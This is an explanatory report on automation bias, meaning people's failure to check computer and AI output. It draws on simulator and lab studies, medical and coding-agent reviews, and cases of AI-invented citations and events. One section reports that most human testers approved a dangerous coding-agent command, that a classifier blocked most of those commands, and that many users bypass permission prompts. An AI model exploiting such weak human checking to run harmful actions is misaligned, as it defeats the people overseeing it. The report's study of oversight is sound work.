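Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before the flights, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots still shut down an engine when the warning system reported a fire that didn't exist.

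This may be less careless than it sounds. An airliner can fly with one engine shut down, while ignoring a real fire could be fatal, so a pilot has reason to act on weak evidence. But that doesn't explain why the pilots didn't act on the other five indicators. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may be to blame, because a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume that he, not the computer, has missed something.

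Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they *felt* accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Holding people accountable may therefore do little unless they feel accountable. Alternatively, careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

In Skitka's simulated flights, half of the 80 students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the other half had no aid. The aid failed to announce six events, which the students could still see on their instruments. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41%. Those without it missed 0.18, or 3%, because they had been watching the instruments all along.

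The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Only one student rejected all of them, and 23% followed all six. Skitka's averages show where the remaining errors came from:

| | Events | Average errors by students with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid worked correctly | 88 | 5.0 |
| Aid failed to announce the event | 6 | 2.4 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 3.9 |
| Total | 100 | 11.3 |

The aid reduced errors overall, but more than half of the remaining errors came from the 12 events on which it failed, where the students were supposed to be the safeguard.

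### Wrong answers that people could have worked out

Students in a flight simulation may miss errors because they are doing several things at once. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, instead used short puzzles of a type that has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The right answer is 5 cents, and checking it takes one sum.

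Across three experiments with 1,372 people, an AI chatbot gave the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. Participants didn't know about this arrangement and could use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked. In the first experiment, which had 359 people, these were the results:

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 46% |
| AI available and right | 71% |
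| AI available and wrong | 32% |

Accuracy was 25 points higher when the chatbot was right and 14 points lower when it was wrong (the paper's abstract gives 15). Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% overstates how much the AI misled people, because many would have fallen for the tempting answer without it. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure, but it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot's wrong answers had no effect on those puzzles, they lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it. That is still a large effect, given that checking an answer takes a few seconds.

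People with access to the AI rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately, and their confidence was about the same whether the AI had been right or wrong, so it didn't help them tell which answers to check.

A lack of time doesn't seem to be the main reason people skip the check, though the evidence is mixed. In the second experiment, participants with only 30 seconds per puzzle solved fewer puzzles, but they followed 72% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 75% among participants with no time limit. However, when Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found that people accepted more wrong answers under time pressure.

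Money and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group that got neither, but still accepted the other 58%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback did more, and few office workers learn immediately that they have approved a mistake.

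Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with using a calculator, which they regard as a deliberate way to save effort. The tool explanation instead holds that people don't check an AI's answers because they treat it like a calculator. The experiments don't show which view is right, because nobody varied whether participants saw the chatbot as a tool. They also can't distinguish a participant who copied a wrong answer from one who thought about the puzzle and made the same mistake.

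Across the three experiments, when people consulted the AI and its answer was wrong, they accepted that answer 73% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 20% of the time. In the other 7% of cases, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline any question. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online and used a language model that answered nearly all the questions wrong.

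In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. In another experiment, when nothing was at stake, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 and lowered the rate of correct answers from 28% to 10%.

The researchers also paid some participants $0.10 for a right answer and took away $0.10 for a wrong one. Declining cost nothing, so it made sense to answer only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI had an average confidence of 74 and declined only 2% of the questions. That was sensible given their confidence, but the confidence was mistaken, like the belief of the manager who puts the error rate at 1%. People without AI had an average confidence of 38 and still declined only 21%, so people guess too much even without AI.

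The payments made people ask for AI advice slightly less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and raised their rate of correct answers from 10% to 17%. That was still about half the rate of people who were paid and had no AI.

In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically. Without payments, people declined to answer 1% of the questions when they saw the advice and 35% when they didn't. Advice therefore makes people decline less often even when they haven't asked for it, which matters for office software that shows an AI summary before the user has formed a view.

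Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would fail on, so their results don't show how often it misleads people in ordinary use. The three more capable models they tested often answered most of the questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one. The experiments measured whether people answered, not whether they checked. But people who no longer notice that they don't know the answer have little reason to look it up.

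### Doctors approving AI-drafted messages

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* used a task closer to professional work than film trivia or puzzles. In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, the doctors failed to correct two-thirds of the wrong drafts on average. Each wrong draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor addressed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

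Fewer wrong drafts may reach patients in practice, because doctors don't have to use them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used only 19% of the drafts an AI produced for them. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the many that nobody answered, so the low rate doesn't mean that they found fault with the rest.

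Other medical studies show that review can work well. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which may make its mistakes easier to spot than those in a language model's plausible sentences.

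In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers audited 50 AI-drafted notes and found one fabricated treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. A doctor who has just treated a patient knows whether she applied a splint, so checking this takes almost no effort.

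Missing information is harder to notice than false information, because nothing on the page draws attention to it. The same audit found six omissions, but when the doctors wrote notes on those cases without AI, they left out the same items 58% of the time. Some of the omissions may therefore have been unimportant, and a fair assessment of AI drafts has to allow for what people leave out without AI.

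Doctors' own estimates of their checking are harder to interpret. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed a group that included 141 UK general practitioners who use AI to write up consultations. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the notes. About 41% said they corrected nearly all the errors, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Roughly half considered the errors insignificant or minor.

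These answers are doctors' own reports, so they leave out errors the doctors missed. If a doctor catches a third of the notes with errors, as in the simulation, and finds errors in 10% of her notes, then about 30% of her notes contain errors.

### Passing tests and other substitutes for a check

People who skip a proper check often rely on something easier to see, such as automated tests that the code has passed. In an experiment from *Looks Fine to Me*, the study of oversight in the previous section, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six small tasks with a coding agent. Two of each person's tasks contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

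Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix it (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had rarely skipped checking altogether. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required tests. The researchers traced how far these efforts got:

| Step | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than the required tests | 65 |
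| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without following these steps.)

The biggest drop was between the first two rows. In one task, the agent's program had to add up a customer's charges, but a defect made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not have revealed the defect. To find it, a participant had to think to enter a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance wasn't zero. Some participants just asked the agent to check its own code.

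Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Looking for longer may have helped them find the defect, but some of the extra time may have gone into repairing it. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The beginners were not correspondingly less confident than the advanced programmers.

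A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

In written work, citations can have the same effect as passing tests. A reference shows where a reader could check a claim, but not that the source exists or supports the claim. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* started verifying things again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

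Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, asked 63 people, mostly researchers and students, to try an AI system that writes literature reviews with citations. The system required them to approve its work at several points. Afterwards, 35% rated their trust in its summaries without further human checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who expected the system to save them more time tended to trust unchecked summaries more. Participants had used the system for only about 15 minutes, and the survey asked about their trust but did not record whether they opened any sources.

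Fluent writing may be the most common substitute for checking. It is some evidence of quality when it comes from a person, since someone who writes clearly about a contract has usually read it. But a language model can write just as clearly about a contract it has misunderstood. Shaw and Nave think that fluent, confident answers lower people's guard. Neither they nor Marcoccia and colleagues compared fluent answers with clumsy ones, so their experiments can't show how much of the effect comes from the writing.

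### One dangerous command among many safe ones

People who supervise coding agents often have to approve small actions one at a time. Anthropic commissioned an experiment to find out how well they do this. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but not that it was about how they responded to permission prompts.

Each tester worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or refused its commands. Partway through, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

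Testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then compared them with its automated classifier, a program that decides whether to block a command, on the same commands. It blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply the following:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

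Combining the testers' decisions with the classifier's would have barely improved on the classifier alone. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, which would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The experiment doesn't show how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

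As the previous section mentioned, testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who saw it late may have differed in other ways. But most testers who saw the command early also approved it, before they had time to grow tired of the prompts, so habituation during the session explains only part of the failure.

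The effort of checking may explain more. The testers were working on somebody else's project in a test environment, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, and they were presumably keen to finish. The experiment shows that a person with little at stake makes a poor safeguard, but the 13.6% may not apply to developers working on their own files, who have more reason to read each prompt.

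Anthropic also chose what to test and how to present the results, and it has a commercial interest in the classifier. The figures could still be right, but an independent replication on real projects would be more convincing.

Actual users may also check more carefully where it seems worthwhile, which would explain why they reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan is written in ordinary language and determines everything that follows, so reading it once can prevent many mistakes. A single command, by contrast, may be one of hundreds and is usually harmless.

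The two rates measure different things, however. A user may reject an error-free plan because she prefers a different approach.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have chosen to see fewer permission prompts, either by using a mode that bypasses them or by telling the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are direct instructions to the computer.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

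The testers saw one dangerous command among many safe ones, while the doctors saw four wrong drafts out of 18. The table compares the main experiments:

| Experiment | Who checked | How common errors were | Errors accepted or missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students in simulated flights | 12 of 100 events | 41% of missing alerts, 65% of wrong instructions |
| Shaw and Nave | Lab and online participants | About half of AI answers | 73% of those consulted |
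| PcMED Project | 20 doctors | 4 of 18 drafts | 67% |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | 36 people who could program | One hidden defect in every three tasks | 61% of hidden defects |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One command per session | 86% |

The rarest errors had the highest miss rate, but the tasks and people differ too much for this comparison to show that rarity was the cause. Better evidence comes from experiments in which people search pictures for a target, such as a weapon in an image of a suitcase, because researchers can change how often the target appears while keeping everything else the same.

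Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it even in trained radiologists and airport security staff. These professionals look for very rare things. For example, about three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

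One explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. Suppose a searcher looks at 10,000 images, of which 100 contain a weapon. If she misses 7% of the weapons and wrongly flags 7% of the harmless images, she misses 7 weapons and raises 693 false alarms. In a standard statistical model of such decisions, demanding stronger evidence could cut her false alarms to about 75 but increase her misses to 30.

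Her total mistakes fall from 700 to about 105, so the change would make sense if all mistakes were equally bad, but at an airport they clearly aren't. An office reviewer faces a milder version of the same problem. If she queries ten budget lines and all turn out to be right, her colleagues may get annoyed, and she may query only the most obvious oddities next time.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse many experiments together to study this kind of shift in standards. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. At work, a reviewer whose standards have shifted might see an odd figure and decide not to query it, while one whose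 mind has wandered might not take it in.

People in these picture-search experiments usually know what the target looks like, but the manager reviewing her budget doesn't know whether it contains a cancelled licence, a wrong price or no mistake at all. Rare errors in documents could therefore be even harder to find, though the picture experiments can't show by how much.

If reviewers behave like Wolfe's searchers, fewer errors will still get past them when the AI is more reliable, but the number won't fall as sharply as the AI's error rate. If half of all outputs contain an error and reviewers miss 7% of those errors, 3.5 errors per 100 outputs get through, compared with 0.3 if 1% of outputs contain an error and reviewers miss 30%. A 50-fold drop in the AI's errors therefore produces only about a 12-fold drop in the errors that reviewers miss.

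## How does one person's unchecked trust become an institution's?

A mistake that one reviewer misses usually reaches other people. Once the manager signs her budget, the cancelled software licence goes with it to the finance director, who adds its figures to those of eleven other departments, and then to the board. Any of them could catch the mistake, but each has some reason to think somebody else has already looked for it.

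### How a draft becomes an official figure

Employers often approve software once, when they buy it, but supervise staff for as long as they employ them. In England and Wales, supervisors of trainee barristers must document each trainee's progress and may not sign them off until they meet set standards, according to *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a High Court judgment about false legal citations. If a firm assessed an AI assistant only at purchase and the supplier switched models six months later, the firm would be using a model it had never assessed.

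A signature can also hide where a document came from. Suppose that 0.5% of the lines were wrong in the budgets the manager used to write herself, and 2% are wrong in the assistant's drafts. In the previous section's example, checking a line was worthwhile only when more than 1.6% of lines were wrong, so the finance director would check a budget that he knew was an AI draft. But this one has the manager's name on it, so he assumes her old error rate and passes it. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by a technology executive, similarly argues that a final signature shows who was accountable for a decision, but not who shaped it.

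The manager, meanwhile, may have read the draft less closely because she knew that finance would go through it.

Over time, shortcuts like these can become normal procedure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. The shuttle had returned safely each time, so they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and gradually accepted more of it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers didn't think they were breaking rules, because each decision followed NASA's procedures and built on the one before.

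An office could drift in the same way. Suppose a firm requires staff to compare every AI-drafted budget with the contracts list. One team skips the comparison in a busy week and nothing seems to go wrong, so it skips it again and eventually stops doing it. A new employee who learns the job from that team may never hear about the list. In one respect the office is worse off than NASA, whose engineers could inspect the damaged O-rings, because a team that no longer opens the contracts list doesn't see the warning signs.

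Professionals may also have a checking routine that doesn't require them to understand the software. In *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, Anthony (2021) studied four groups in an investment bank over two years. The bankers used "validating practices" to confirm that a financial analysis was trustworthy, but they could follow these without understanding the calculations. Anthony calls trusting a tool without understanding how it works "black boxing". In one arrangement, junior bankers assembled the analyses, and junior and senior bankers divided the validation. With a division like this, a junior could assume that a senior would notice any implausible result, while the senior assumed that the junior had got the inputs right.

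Black boxing isn't always a mistake. The manager can compare a language model's draft with the contracts list without knowing how the model works. But a validation routine is a poor substitute for understanding when it only confirms that an analysis looks like others of its kind.

### The accounts that courts presumed correct

In the British Post Office scandal, an institution kept trusting a computer system after many of its users had reported that its figures were wrong. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Horizon recorded transactions and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a branch had less, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting. In December 2019 the High Court found that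 bugs in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls many times. Parliament passed a law in 2024 to quash the remaining convictions.

People treated Horizon, which was not AI, as a ledger. Subpostmasters checked it by counting their cash, and rang a helpline when the totals didn't match. But they couldn't see Fujitsu's records of faults, and many believed nobody else had the problem because the helpline told them so. The Post Office then treated the mismatch as evidence against the subpostmaster. This resembles automation bias at the scale of an organisation, because the Post Office's investigators favoured Horizon's figures over evidence that contradicted them.

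The law made a similar assumption. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, argued that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by wrong data. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. This is close to Nickel's view that people may rely on technology until they have a specific reason for doubt.

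The presumption works well enough when a fault is obvious, as with a calculator's broken display, but badly when a system produces a plausible but wrong balance. The problem is worse when the Post Office and Fujitsu hold the evidence a defendant would need to challenge the balance.

However, over-trust explains only part of the scandal, because some people did know about Horizon's faults. The Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had known about serious problems with the system's reliability and had failed to disclose them to defendants.

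### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, a Safety Advisory Group in Birmingham advised that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa the following month. The push for this came mainly from West Midlands Police. A police report supporting the ban later cited a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never happened.

Two official accounts show how false claims spread. One is the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs. The other is *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), a letter from Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary. Cooke compared what the police said on each occasion with recordings, documents and the accounts of Dutch officers.

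| Date | What the police provided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Spoken briefing to the advisory group | Broadly accurate |
| 10 October | Letter about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam | Several false or exaggerated claims, some from an AI search |
| 16 October | Second spoken briefing, at the meeting that confirmed the ban | Did not repeat the letter's false claims |
| 24 October | Written report for a fresh look at the decision | Repeated the claims and added the West Ham match |
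| 1 December and 6 January | Evidence to MPs | The chief constable denied that the match came from AI |
| 12 January | Letter to MPs | Confirmed that the match came from Microsoft's Copilot assistant |

The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared eight days later. But the letter of 10 October came before the decision, and Cooke thinks its inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban.

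The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material. Cooke found that some of the written report had not passed through that structure, and that the commander in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing it. The advisory group was another possible safeguard. Its chair had asked for "robust" information, but the Home Affairs Committee found that the group did not challenge the police enough. The MPs accepted that the group's members would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organisation, but noted that the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

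As the match was reported up the hierarchy, its source was lost. The chief constable told MPs in December that it came from "social media scraping". In January he told them that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. By then, others in the force knew about Copilot's role. The Home Affairs Committee criticised his lack of curiosity but concluded that he had not intentionally misled it.

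The JC, a newspaper, reports that an assistant chief constable told an ethics panel in September 2025 that the force already had a policy on permitted uses of Copilot but was still working out what training to give. However, the policy didn't prevent this use, which was unauthorised according to evidence seen by the Home Affairs Committee. The force suspended Copilot, and Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reports that the suspension was still in place in March. In August, the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), said it was investigating several people, including a staff member who allegedly found inaccurate information through AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

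The case contains only indirect evidence that anyone saw Copilot as a tool. The chief constable thought its answer was a Google result, but he was describing a search someone else had made. Cooke attributes much of the failure to confirmation bias, saying the force had formed a view of Maccabi's supporters and overstated the evidence for it. He lists eight inaccuracies in the written report and traces only one, the West Ham match, to AI. Another was the claim that 5,000 Dutch officers policed the Amsterdam match. Dutch commanders told inspectors they had deployed 1,200, and that the 5,000 figure was for a match in Paris. If officers failed to check what people had told them, their failure to check Copilot may have had little to do with how they saw it.

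### A consultancy report with invented references

In 2025 Deloitte Australia partly refunded its fee for a government report that contained references to works that don't exist. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed an automated system for penalising jobseekers, and published it in July. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague of his with a book she had never written, on a subject outside her field.

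In October, Deloitte released a corrected version that removed the false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In it, the firm also disclosed that it had used a "tool chain" based on one of OpenAI's language models. Deloitte repaid the final instalment, and the department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

At least Deloitte and its client could have looked up the references before publication. Deloitte was selling its expertise and presumably had a review process, and a client who pays for an expert report may reasonably expect the experts to have checked it. Neither has explained in detail who was supposed to check the references or why they didn't, so any explanation is a guess. The phrase "tool chain" is weak evidence of how the consultants saw the AI, because it describes the software in a methodology section and appeared only after the errors had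 come to light.

Rudge's discovery shows the value of a reader who knows the subject. Someone who knows the professor's work notices straight away that the title looks odd, while most people see a plausible title by a real professor and take it as evidence of research.

### Invented cases in court

Court cases offer better evidence of what people thought, because lawyers have to explain themselves to a judge. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and a judge sanctioned them in 2023 (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The lawyer who did the research said he had thought of ChatGPT as a kind of super search engine and hadn't realised it could invent cases. This is direct evidence that he saw it as a tool, although he was facing punishment when he said it and had a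 reason to present the mistake as innocent.

One lawyer relied too much on an AI assistant. The other had worked with him for decades and trusted him too much, so he signed the brief without checking the cases.

The *Ayinde* case in London was similar. A trainee barrister representing a client of Haringey Law Centre, a charity, cited five cases that didn't exist. The centre didn't normally verify barristers' citations, and its chief executive said it had never occurred to him that a barrister would rely on cases that weren't real. When the other side couldn't find the cases, the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The chief executive approved it but asked for "I" and "me" to be changed to "we". That edit turned one person's unchecked claims into the organisation's position. A judge later ordered the barrister and the centre to pay £2,000 each.

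The barrister denied using AI for her research, but said she might have used AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The High Court thought she had either invented the citations deliberately or used AI and denied it, but did not decide which. So the case shows how an organisation can adopt false citations, but not that AI was the source.

The judges also described AI as "a tool", but held that lawyers must check its research as they would check a trainee's work or information from the internet. People can, at least in principle, call something a tool and still supervise it like a junior colleague.

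False citations can survive several stages of review. In June 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited two nonexistent cases when it opposed the appeals of two people facing extradition to Romania. According to the AI Incident Database, the citations probably came from generative AI. The Law Gazette reported that junior counsel repeated them in a further document. In September a judge allowed the appeals to proceed, according to the High Court's *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026), apparently without anyone noticing the problem. The false citations came to light before the hearing the following February. The barrister Matthew Lee, quoted in Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, sees this as an example of how easily invented material passes from one document to another. The CPS said that a reviewing lawyer had not verified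 the citations adequately. The citations did not affect the outcome of the appeals.

In November 2026 another false citation by the CPS became public. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor had cited an imaginary case. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search. AI answers that appear among ordinary search results are a problem for any explanation based on how people see AI, because someone who doesn't realise that a text came from AI can't see the AI as either a tool or a colleague.

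Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It records who used the AI, what the AI invented and what the court did about it. The database had 712 decisions by the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

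The total has more than tripled in eleven months, but new cases have become less frequent during 2026. Robert gives 462 new cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, which would reduce the number of false citations even if lawyers checked no more carefully. He also thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered.

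Hicks notes that most of the decisions involve people who represented themselves. These people usually have no colleague or supervisor to review their work, so the total is weak evidence of how errors get through organisations.

### Why failures are a biased sample

Researchers hear about these incidents because something went wrong and somebody noticed. When a clerk looks up an invented case and deletes the citation, no judgment or inquiry follows. To find out whether seeing AI as a tool makes failure more likely, researchers would also need to know how people saw it in offices that caught their mistakes. Suppose 80% of the lawyers who filed invented cases thought of AI as a search engine. This would mean little if 80% of the lawyers who checked their citations thought so too.

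The cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with access to a legal database can show that a cited case doesn't exist, but it takes more skill to show that a real case doesn't support the argument. The Charlotin figures therefore can't measure how often misused real cases go undetected, or what share of AI-assisted filings contain any error.

The tool explanation could apply to the first step in each of these chains, when somebody accepted the AI's output. Many of the later failures involved trust between people. A lawyer trusted an old colleague, a law centre trusted its barrister, and an advisory group trusted the police. Calling the AI an employee would not obviously have helped any of them, because they failed to check a document from another person.

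### A simulated population of AI users

A simulation can explore what would have happened if people had seen their colleagues behave differently, which case studies can't show. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Ahana Biswas (2026) simulated 400 people, or agents, who face 100 tasks in turn. (A different Biswas ran the experiment on belief updating in an earlier section.) For each task, an agent can work alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked or check it.

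Agents estimate the value of each option, subtract its cost and usually choose the best. The value of accepting an answer depends on their trust in the AI:

Trust = believed chance of a correct answer + ½ × believed chance of a partly correct one

The agent chooses partly at random. The probability of each option is proportional to e^(10 × value), so small differences in value matter a lot. If accepting is worth 0.60, checking 0.55 and working alone 0.40, the agent accepts 57% of the time, checks 35% and works alone 8%.

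After using the AI, agents update their beliefs with a running count like the one in the section on routine use, but with three outcomes: correct, partly correct and wrong. An agent who checks the AI's answer adds the true outcome to the count. An agent who accepts the answer without checking adds a smaller amount and may record the outcome as better than it was. Agents can also learn from their network neighbours' experiences.

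Biswas then adds social proof, which means that accepting unchecked answers becomes more attractive when others do it:

Value of accepting = trust − cost of using the AI + s × share of neighbours who accepted last time

Here *s* is the strength of the social pull. If *s* is 0.3 and 60% of an agent's neighbours accepted, the value of accepting rises by 0.18. The agent in the example would then accept 89% of the time and check 9% of the time, even though the AI and the effort of checking are unchanged.

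Without social proof, the results depended mainly on task difficulty and AI quality. The simulation measures over-reliance as the average error accepted unchecked per task, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a partly correct one as ½. Over-reliance was 0.03 with a good AI and easy tasks, and 0.28 with a poor AI and hard tasks.

Learning from neighbours' experiences made agents' trust more alike but hardly changed the average. The average shifted more when agents adopted their neighbours' opinions directly, because well-connected agents could then influence the rest. When the well-connected agents started out distrustful, over-reliance fell from 0.299 to 0.272.

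Social proof had a much larger effect. With a poor AI and hard tasks, raising *s* from 0 to 0.6 cut checking from 29% of tasks to 0.2% and increased over-reliance from 0.30 to 0.52. The decline was gradual, and Biswas points out that this would make it harder to notice in a real workplace.

A simplified version of the model can behave more abruptly. If *u* is the share of agents who accept unchecked answers and *c* is the advantage of being careful, the group settles where:

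u = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (s × u − c)))

With *s* at 0.6 and *c* at 0.3, this has two stable solutions, at about 7% and 93%. The same group could end up checking nearly everything or almost nothing, depending on where it started. The full simulation did not show this split, probably because its agents differ and their beliefs keep changing.

Biswas also tested three remedies, starting from a social pull of 0.3:

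| Condition | Change to the model | Tasks checked |
|---|---|---|
| No social proof | None | 29% |
| Social proof, no remedy | Accepting gains up to 0.3 | 4% |
| Cheaper checking | Checking a typical hard task costs about 0.11 less | 12% |
| Weaker social proof | Accepting gains up to 0.18 instead of 0.3 | 17% |
| Visible checking | Checking gains up to 1.0 when neighbours check | 100% |

Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checks easier. But the two remedies were not tested at equal strength. Visible checking could add up to 1.0 to the value of checking, about nine times what the easier check saved, and Biswas reports that weaker versions produced only a partial recovery. A separate analysis of the same difficult conditions found that the effort of checking affected over-reliance more than any other factor. The table therefore doesn't show that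 an employer would waste money by making checks easier.

Biswas also assumed that seeing colleagues skip checks makes people want to skip them, and simulated the consequences for a whole population, but did not estimate the strength of the effect from real workplaces. In the simulation, the quality of the AI and the network of neighbours never change. Agents don't have managers, sign off each other's work or lose track of where a document came from, as people did in the police and court cases. They also don't see the AI as a tool or a colleague, so checking can collapse in the model without any such belief.

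Biswas proposes a field experiment that varies whether people can see their colleagues using AI output with or without checking it. If the model is right, people who mostly see unchecked use should gradually check less themselves.

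## Do explanations, warnings and training make people check better?

Most advice on over-trust concerns the individual user. Designers show users the AI's reasons, make them think before they see its answer, or remind them that it can be wrong, and employers send them on courses. Some of these remedies make people accept fewer wrong answers. But people can also accept fewer wrong answers by rejecting more answers overall, including correct ones.

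### Better judgement or more suspicion

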